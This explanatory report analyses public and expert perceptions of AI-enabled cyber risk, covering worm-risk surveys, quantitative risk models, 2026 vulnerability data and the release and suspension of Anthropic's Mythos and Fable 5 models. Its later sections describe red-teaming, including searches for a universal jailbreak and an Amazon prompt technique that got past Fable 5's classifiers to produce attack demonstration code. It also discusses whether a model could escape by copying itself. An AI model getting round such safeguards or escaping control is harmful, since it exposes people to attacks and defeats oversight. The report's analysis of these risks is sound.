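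Specialists may be subject to the same effect outside their own fields. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated the severity of risks they had studied, then chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the top concerns. The experts may have chosen it because they hear about it often, or because they cared about something the severity scale left out.

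### "It won't happen to me"

A person can believe that AI-enabled hacking is a serious danger and still feel safe. Carbone and colleagues asked the Italian workers to rate their own risk from cyber threats against that of people of the same age and IT skill, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"). The average answer was about −0.85, close to "less at risk". The IT workers were more optimistic than the others, even though they were comparing themselves with people of similar skill.

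Some of this optimism may be justified. If ten careless people in a group of 100 suffer most of the thefts, the other 90 are right to say their risk is below average. The optimistic workers also reported taking more precautions. Carbone and colleagues conclude that optimism slightly reduces precautions, but negative scores on their scale mean optimism, so their negative coefficient seems to show the opposite. Nobody checked which workers became victims.

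Optimism of this kind could help explain why widespread worry about hacking leads to so little action, as could the belief that hackers want only rich or important targets. It is less clear that people are optimistic about their own exposure to AI in general. The German survey asked about risk to the respondent personally and to society, and the two sets of answers matched so closely that the researchers analysed only the personal ones. (Strictly, a close correlation would also appear if everyone rated their own risk a little lower than society's.)

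Some people worry about what AI will do to others rather than to themselves. In Anthropic's survey, 56% of people were worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of them said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Perhaps the worried people underestimate their own dependence, but many may be thinking of others, such as their children.

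### How distrust cuts both ways

Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so they have to rely on others to find its faults and limit its use. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how the public sees the industry, but this result is unfavorable to AI companies.

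Distrust can make the same capability more worrying. Someone who trusts a company to test its model carefully, and hold it back if necessary, has less reason to worry about a model that can hack than someone who expects the company to rush its release. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general, and were most concerned about unintended consequences. Their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI.

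*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that trust in organisations matters much less than trust in the science. A person may believe a company's researchers are honest and still doubt that anybody understands the models well enough to control them. More openness from the company would not remove that doubt.

Distrust can also make people take warnings less seriously. A company that announces that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very good. Suppose that someone thinks there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. If the company would issue a warning with probability a when the danger is real and f when it is not, then after hearing a warning she should believe that

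chance of danger = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

If p is 20%, a is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the announcement raises her estimate to 69%. If she suspects that the company would make the same announcement 60% of the time for publicity, her estimate rises only to 27%. Reassurance is likewise weak evidence when it comes from a company that would call its model safe whether or not it was. A person who distrusts AI companies may therefore doubt that AI is very capable and still worry about what the companies will do with it.

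This would fit the public's combination of high concern and low expectations, but it is an inference, because the surveys measured trust in companies' decisions, not belief in their warnings. Some evidence also points against widespread dismissal. Yam told Wiblin that only 21% of Americans thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% thought they were making it a smaller deal. But that question did not mention companies, and people may be more sceptical of a warning from a firm with something to sell.

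Distrust of AI companies lowers belief in a capability only if people have no better source of information. University AI experts distrust AI companies about as much as the public does, yet AI experts as a whole expect more from the technology. Experts can run the models themselves or read independent tests. Other people may find a result from a body such as the AI Security Institute more convincing than a company's announcement, because the institute has no model to sell.

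### Disagreement is not always ignorance

Specialists sometimes assume that the public worries because it lacks knowledge and that better information would calm it, a view critics call the knowledge deficit model. Studies of AI give it mixed support. In *Between AI fear and digital agency*, technically confident people saw less risk. But *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day at work and at home were less worried than others about every harm listed, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents.

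People may consider more than probability when they judge a danger. *High impact low probability events* notes that experts concentrate on estimates of deaths, while laypeople also consider whether a risk can be controlled, could become a catastrophe or threatens future generations. Consent also matters, since climbers choose to climb, but people whose hospital is hacked by an AI model had no say in whether it was built. Yam similarly pointed out that people decided to use the internet but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Fairness and accountability matter as well, including whether the people who profit from a model are the ones who will suffer if it fails. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answer, chosen by 47%, was to make companies legally liable for harm.

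The 2013 participants judged the size of a risk separately from its acceptability. They gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. Those who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles, which scored 50, to be nearly eight times safer. These figures are rough, since the same small group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. But they show why a rating of "too risky" cannot be used as an estimate of deaths.

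Laypeople can also know facts that experts don't. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated their land. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last three weeks, because they assumed that radioactive caesium would bind to the soil, as it does in clay. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants could still absorb it, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists also tried penning sheep on plots treated with a mineral that absorbs caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep would do badly in pens and spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the trial. A hospital technician who knows which machines can't be updated may likewise know something about the risk of an AI-assisted attack that security experts don't.

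The scientists were wrong because they shared an assumption, so asking more scientists would not have corrected the mistake. AI experts also share assumptions. Field found that 41% of experts who knew little about instrumental convergence believed future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 29% of those who knew the idea better.

Experts may also have a stake in how a risk is judged. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* reports that experts generally see about as much risk as the public does, but rate a risk far lower when they are responsible for managing it. These experts, like staff at AI companies, may know about safeguards that outsiders cannot see, or may be reluctant to think that their own work is dangerous.

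### What values cannot settle

Lay beliefs about AI can still be wrong. Whether a model can take over a company's network is a factual question that a test can answer, and a person's objection to the way companies impose risks on others does not affect the result.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent an attack that would do $20 billion in damage. Someone who counts only money would buy it if the chance of the attack is above 5%. Someone who thinks harm imposed without consent should count double would buy it if the chance is above 2.5%. If both put the chance at 4%, they will disagree about the safeguard because they weigh the harm differently, and neither has made a mistake. But if one puts the chance at 4% and the other at 0.4%, at least one of them is wrong about how likely the attack is.

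Values affect which facts people look for. Somebody has to decide whether to test a model against banks or hospitals, and how much evidence to demand before restricting it. Those choices can leave a danger unmeasured, which is a good reason to involve people like the Cumbrian farmers in making them. But the farmers' claims about sheep and pens were factual, and they turned out to be right. The public's expectation of slower AI progress is also a factual claim, and whether it is right doesn't depend on why people dislike AI.

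## From capability to harm

A person can be right about what AI can do and still expect far too much or too little harm. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, so anyone who thought then that AI could do this was right. To work out how many real companies would suffer, they would also have needed to know how many attackers could use such a model, how many of those would want to, how often defences would stop them and how much each success would cost. In its simplest form the calculation is

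expected damage per year = able attackers × chance that each attacks × chance of success × damage per success

Defence can change every factor that determines harm. Limiting access to the best models reduces the number of capable attackers, and the threat of arrest deters some of them. Software fixes make attacks more likely to fail, and good backups reduce the damage from those that succeed.

### An illustration with invented numbers

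Suppose that 20 groups can launch a certain kind of destructive cyberattack. Each group has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, and every attack succeeds and causes $10 billion in damage. Now suppose AI gives more groups the same ability.

| | Able groups | Damage per attack | Expected damage per year | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | $10 billion | $4 billion | 33% |
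| AI spreads the ability and defences stay the same | 100 | $10 billion | $20 billion | 87% |
| AI spreads the ability and defences improve | 40 | $5 billion | $4 billion | 55% |

Two people who agree that AI could make 100 groups dangerous can therefore differ by $16 billion a year in the losses they expect, if only one of them thinks defenders will hold the number to 40 and halve the damage from each attack. In the last row, the expected loss is the same as before AI, but attacks are twice as frequent, so somebody who followed the news could easily conclude that the danger had doubled.

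Multiplying also treats the groups as independent, which exaggerates the risk when there are many groups. If ten groups rely on the same software flaw, the first attack will alert the software's maker, and the fix will stop the other nine.

### Who is able, and who is willing

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, sort attackers by the largest operation they can carry out. Their figures for the number of attackers are rough because they come from a small survey.

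| Attackers | Largest operation | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 | About 1 million |
| Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 10 to 50 |
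| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | About 5 |

There are far fewer attackers at each step up the scale. If AI gave a quarter of the individual professionals an ability that only states had before, the number of attackers with that ability would rise from a few dozen to between 2,500 and 25,000.

It is much harder to know how many of them would use it. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released computer worms, malicious programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. Some infected tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, individuals could no longer carry out such attacks, and states were behind the major attacks of recent years. Halstead and Righetti conclude that many people would release worms again if AI made it easy enough.

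That is plausible, but a hacker in 2001 may have had different motives from a criminal in 2026. Someone who makes a living from extortion has little to gain from destroying data at random, and a worm that disrupts many countries attracts a lot of police attention. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. If so, most of the extra harm should take familiar forms, such as theft and ransom demands.

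States have a different reason to hold back, since their victims may retaliate. Respondents to GovAI's survey disagreed most about how willing states are to attack and how much mid-level attackers can already do.

### GovAI's study of worms

The study concerns worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers. The best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, are both from 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. An off-switch that WannaCry's makers had included by accident stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that without these limits, either kind of attack could have cost around $100 billion. The damage from a successful worm can therefore vary a hundredfold for reasons unrelated to its makers' capability.

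The authors chose worms because lacking one ability seems to hold most attackers back. A destructive worm needs what the authors call an elite exploit, a program that can take control of more than ten million computers without their users doing anything. Making one is much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases at least ten times harder. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. By the end of June, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya.

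Between July 2025 and January 2026, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each wave. Respondents read an early version of the study and estimated the risk from worms in two situations:

1. AI does not improve any further.
2. A study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time effort.

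By default, they were to assume that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards.

Both direct estimates of risk were higher in the second situation. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 about tripled, and median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A risk model built from separate estimates of ability, willingness and damage gave a smaller increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, partly because it counts only the first major attack.

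A three- to fivefold increase in estimated risk is large, but much smaller than the increase in the number of able attackers. If "moderately skilled" hackers are the individual professionals in the table, and only states had the ability before, the second situation has at least 45 times as many able attackers. The respondents must have thought that most of the newcomers would not attack, would fail, or would do less damage than a state, and perhaps they also expected defenders to adapt.

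The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are probably too late, because AI was still weak at developing exploits at the time of the survey and improved dramatically in 2026. They do not think AI has reached this level yet, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would reach it. Whether the forecasts come true could therefore depend on a company's decision about release, even if everyone agrees about what the model can do.

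With about 20 respondents, a median could move noticeably if two or three people changed their minds. The study recommends treating the numbers as accurate only to the nearest power of ten. It also leaves out deaths, political effects and every kind of cyberattack except data-destroying worms.

### SaferAI's nine models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of attack. Murray works at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk. He and his colleagues built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attacker and target. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

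The researchers first used records of past attacks to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers use little or no AI. They then asked how the factors would change if AI reached various scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Because the estimates were uncertain, they repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and calculated the damage, which gave a range of results.

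To estimate the chance of success, the models break an attack into steps. If an attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each one:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has five steps. The attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the last, so the attack has a 2% chance of success. If AI raises the four easier steps to 95%, the chance of success only doubles, to 4%. If it raises the hard step to 50% and leaves the others unchanged, the chance rises to 20%. A person could therefore overestimate the harm despite being right that AI had become excellent at most of what hackers do, or underestimate it after noticing only one improvement.

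In seven of the nine models, attackers using the best AI of 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. The expected damage was significantly higher still if AI could reliably complete every task in the two tests. Mythos Preview has come close to that on one of the tests, Cybench, where it got nearly the maximum score according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

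The two studies differ on where AI helps attackers most. In GovAI's study, building a worm has one hard step, and AI's help with that step puts a state's weapon within reach of individuals. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained most of the increase, and that AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Both findings could be right, because GovAI chose worms for their narrow bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti themselves note that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure require a much wider range of abilities. A model that makes worms easy to build would not necessarily make it easy to shut down a power station.

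SaferAI's estimates rest on even fewer people than GovAI's. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion between them. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated estimates were similar to the human ones for chances of success, but often lower for how much AI would add to the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They were also more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

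Human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about chances of success, partly because a chance cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, better tests of AI's hacking ability would do little to settle the largest disagreements, which are about how many people would use that ability and how much damage they would do.

### What has happened so far

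Increasingly capable models came out through most of 2026, so any effect on ordinary people might have begun to show. In spring, Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 4,682 adults, found that about nine in ten Americans had encountered at least one kind of cyberattack or attempted scam, and that 17% had lost money to one. These figures seem to cover people's whole lives, so they describe the background level of attacks and scams rather than the effect of new models.

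The best evidence on recent change comes from two polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, at about the time of the first poll. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share of American adults who experienced a cyber incident.

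The lack of a detectable increase doesn't mean that there was no increase. Suppose that each poll had asked 1,000 people, and that 10% had reported an incident in the first poll. The share in the second would have to be about 2.6 points higher to be statistically significant, so the number of victims could rise by a fifth without the polls detecting it. The polls would be much better at ruling out a doubling. People also don't always know that they are victims. For example, an employee may never hear that their company paid a ransom.

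The number of known software flaws, by contrast, has risen steeply. By mid-November 2026, companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Epoch AI found that serious flaws across 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April, when Mythos Preview came out, and by 262% in May.

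Much of this increase could be the result of people looking harder for flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI thinks greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the surge. Past totals also change as organisations revise their records. Epoch AI's figure for the highest month before Mythos rose from about 440 serious flaws to about 490, which makes the later increase slightly smaller. A higher count could also mean that software is becoming safer, because attackers can no longer use the flaws that companies find and fix first.

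VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. With twice as many flaws, a steady share means attackers are exploiting about twice as many, or 1,400 out of 100,000 instead of 700 out of 50,000. The number of victims need not double, because the same criminals may have more flaws to choose from.

Data on breaches are more worrying than the polls. International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026) reports that the Identity Theft Resource Center counted more disclosed data breaches in the first half of 2026 than in the period before. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), an article by a law firm, cites Verizon's analysis of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of them, and for the first time this was more common than using stolen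 passwords. If AI doubled the number of breaches through software flaws and left all others unchanged, the total would rise by 31%, which would matter a great deal to security teams but might not be noticed by the public.

Most of the breaches that Verizon studied must have happened before Mythos Preview, and the FBI's loss figures are older still. Reported cybercrime losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion, but they were growing quickly before AI could do much hacking. The total for 2026 will not come out until 2027. If it is near $25 billion, it will match the median LEAP expert's forecast for slow AI progress, and the growth will be similar to that of earlier years.

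People's beliefs about recent events may not match any of these measures. In YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), a poll from late November, 65% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on the country's computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. Outages often have causes other than an attack, such as a faulty update, but people affected by one may draw conclusions before they learn the cause.

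### The British assessment to 2028

In November 2026 the NCSC published a forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the agency warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered cyberattack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China is probably the country best equipped to carry one out. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the attackers could be criminals as well as states, and that they could use AI-powered malware to demand a ransom.

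British intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a chance of about 55% to 75%. The forecast is only that an attack will happen, so a ransom demand that closed a water company's billing office for a day might count. The forecast is therefore compatible with Sentinel's April estimate of a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast came true, because investigators cannot always establish whether an intruder used AI.

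The NCSC puts much of the blame on defenders. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," said its chief executive, Richard Horne (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). In *Cyber chief*, the press release for the warning, the agency calls for urgent investment because AI can find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have left unfixed for years. The NCSC has a reason to sound alarmed because it wants companies to spend more on security, although, like the AI Security Institute, it has no AI model to sell. Outsiders cannot check the classified part of its evidence.

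### The case that alarm is overdone

Security specialists who think the alarm has gone too far mostly accept that AI is good at hacking, but they object to the inference that this will lead to catastrophe. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson (2026) that people were reasoning that AI could hack everything, so it could control everything, so it would kill everyone. He thinks neither conclusion follows from the claim before it.

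Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, made a similar objection to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the attack would work, how the agents would keep control of the computers they had taken, or how they would evade the police. In the chain from capability to harm, Amodei had described an ability and a very large loss but had said little about the attack's chance of success.

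Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, disputes that an AI model could escape by copying itself onto thousands of ordinary computers, because the most capable models run only on extremely expensive machines that exist almost entirely in data centres. This is a good argument against that danger, but it doesn't cover a state that steals a model and has its own data centres. It also has little bearing on smaller models that people can already download. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE claims that some of these models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

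That result also supports the sceptics, because if weaker models could already find many of the same flaws, Mythos Preview did not suddenly give attackers a new ability. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. Sceptics also pointed out that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests.

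Epoch AI examined these arguments in June and accepted only some of them. It agreed that the improvement in finding flaws was uncertain. But it found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on about 15 tests, which mostly measure the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the comparisons that made the two models look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

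The sceptics' best evidence is that the share of Americans reporting cyber incidents did not detectably change between June and September, even though AI could do far more by September than it could a year earlier. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, argues that companies can monitor AI agents, limit their permissions and spot unusual behaviour, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. On this view, cyber defence is a familiar job that has become harder, and talk of an apocalypse distracts people from doing it.

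### The case that harm is delayed

The flat polls would be much stronger evidence if attackers had been free to use the best models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and restricts access to it. It says Fable 5, which it released to everyone, gives attackers no such unique ability, and that US government researchers found Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying this, but if it is right, the polls compared incidents before and after the launch of a model that was not supposed to help attackers much. They show little about what would happen if everyone had an unrestricted Mythos 5.

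A quiet summer is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, as was the lack of an AI-caused infrastructure disaster before 2025. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm had tripled from 5% to 15%, the chance of having none in any three months would have fallen only from 98.7% to 96.0%. Household polls are better suited to common crimes such as fraud, which happen often enough for a poll to measure.

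The events of 2017 suggest that harm can follow quickly once a powerful tool is available to everyone. The second of the two big worms appeared less than three months after the Shadow Brokers' publication. Attackers willing to cause that much damage had lacked the means, so the calm of early 2017 was poor evidence that there were few of them. This is a single case, however, and its attackers were not the lone hackers that GovAI's survey asked about.

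Defenders' speed matters as much as attackers' ability. Suppose a software company announces a flaw, a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix, and attackers need 25 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28. Installing the fix in 15 days would reduce that to 13, still more than twice the original five. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. By December the NCSC was making a similar point, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of the best models changed the calculation of risk for every organisation.

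The weakness of this argument is that its supporters can always say the harm has not happened yet. They need to name a date or an event that would prove them wrong, and the obvious candidate is the public release of a downloadable model at Mythos's level, without safeguards. They would expect the number of flaws that attackers exploit and the losses that victims report to rise sharply within months, while sceptics would expect defenders to cope. If both measures stayed on their earlier trends for a year after the release, restricted access could no longer explain the lack of harm.

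## How the gap enters release, access and containment decisions

People who disagree about AI's abilities make different decisions about a model when their beliefs fall on opposite sides of the point at which restricting it becomes worthwhile. A slight disagreement can therefore lead to opposite decisions, and people who disagree widely can still make the same one.

### A rule for restricting a model

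Suppose a company or a government is deciding whether to keep a new model from the public. A simple rule is to restrict it when

p × H × r > C

where p is the probability that the model would enable serious harm, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that the restriction would prevent, and C is the cost of restricting. If H is $10 billion, r is 0.5 and C is $1 billion, restricting is worthwhile when p is above 20%. A person who puts p at 10% expects the restriction to prevent $500 million of harm, which is less than it costs, so she would release the model. A person who puts p at 30% expects it to prevent $1.5 billion and would restrict it. If restricting cost only $100 million, the threshold would be 2% and both would restrict.

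Beliefs about capability also affect r. Someone who thinks rival companies already have equally good models will expect a restriction to achieve little, because attackers can use those models instead. If r is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, even certainty of harm would not justify the restriction. If r is 0.9, roughly what biosecurity forecasters expected of their pair of safeguards, the threshold falls to 11%. People who argue about whether a model is dangerous are therefore often arguing about both what it can do and how much it adds to what other models can do.

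The rule does not account for who bears C and who bears H. A company that bears C while others bear H will restrict too seldom if it considers only its own losses, and a government that bears neither may restrict too often. The rule also uses a single average figure for harm, although a small chance of a far larger loss might deserve more weight than the average gives it. It allows only two choices, but a company can also release a model to some people, or to everyone with some abilities blocked. Finally, it assumes the decision is final, although new evidence may arrive within weeks.

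### Anthropic withholds a model

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. That assessment was a poor guide to how well the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit flaws. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times.

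Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so anyone watching only for deliberate work on hacking could easily have missed it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack in the morning.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it would give access to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This would let them find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

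Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. For some, it published cryptographic hashes. These are digital fingerprints that let people check later that the company already had the details in April. It also hired security professionals to review the model's reports. In 89% of 198 cases, they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

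The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before those systems. According to Epoch AI, the institute later reported three successes in ten attempts on the second simulation too.

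Neither simulation had anyone defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Someone who knows how many hospitals run old software might take this as a high p, while someone who works in a bank with a good security team might take it as a low one.

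Companies that tried the model were mostly impressed. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both companies were working with Anthropic, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so neither is neutral.

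Doubters such as curl's lead developer mainly questioned whether the model was better at finding flaws. If they were right, withholding the model did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, but it still kept them from using its stronger ability to turn known flaws into attacks.

### Release, recall and return

By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the project to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It said that it would need very robust safeguards for a general release of its own, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built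 them yet.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Either the safeguards had been almost finished on 2 June, or the company had settled for weaker ones than it had described. In its favour, Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. Testers, including the US government and the AI Security Institute, also spent thousands of hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. They found none, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

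Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. The blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Many of the other sessions presumably came from security staff, because their ordinary work looks most like an attack.

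At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

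Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed the government was acting on a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. It argued that suspending models over such reports across the industry would halt nearly all new models, because nobody can make one that resists every jailbreak.

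Officials gave a different account. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

The report came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Their prompts had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

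The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms during routine programming. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

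### Mistaken belief, commerce or geopolitics

Asking what new fact would have changed a decision helps show whether it came from a belief about capability or from some other motive. If Mythos Preview had turned out no better at hacking than Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had no security reason to withhold it in April. The AI Security Institute found that it was better, so the decision fits a belief that outside evidence supports, even if it also suited the company. The announcement advertised the model to some of the world's largest software buyers, who were to pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) once their free credits ran out. But a company that cared only about sales would probably have sold it to everyone, unless it lacked the computing power to serve them.

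Commercial motives probably mattered more in the June release. Anthropic could charge the general public for Fable 5, and it expected competitors to catch up within a year. That expectation is also a legitimate reason to release, because holding a model back prevents less harm when others will soon offer a similar one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is acting on this reasoning or on a desire for revenue.

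The June directive is the hardest to classify. If Anthropic's tests were sound, officials had mistaken an ordinary ability for an exceptional one, and cutting off Fable 5 could prevent almost none of the harm they had seen demonstrated. Anthropic has a stake in this claim, but others can easily check it because several of the models it tested were publicly available. Officials may also have worried, reasonably, that a more serious way around the model's safeguards existed, since researchers had found a minor one within three days of its launch.

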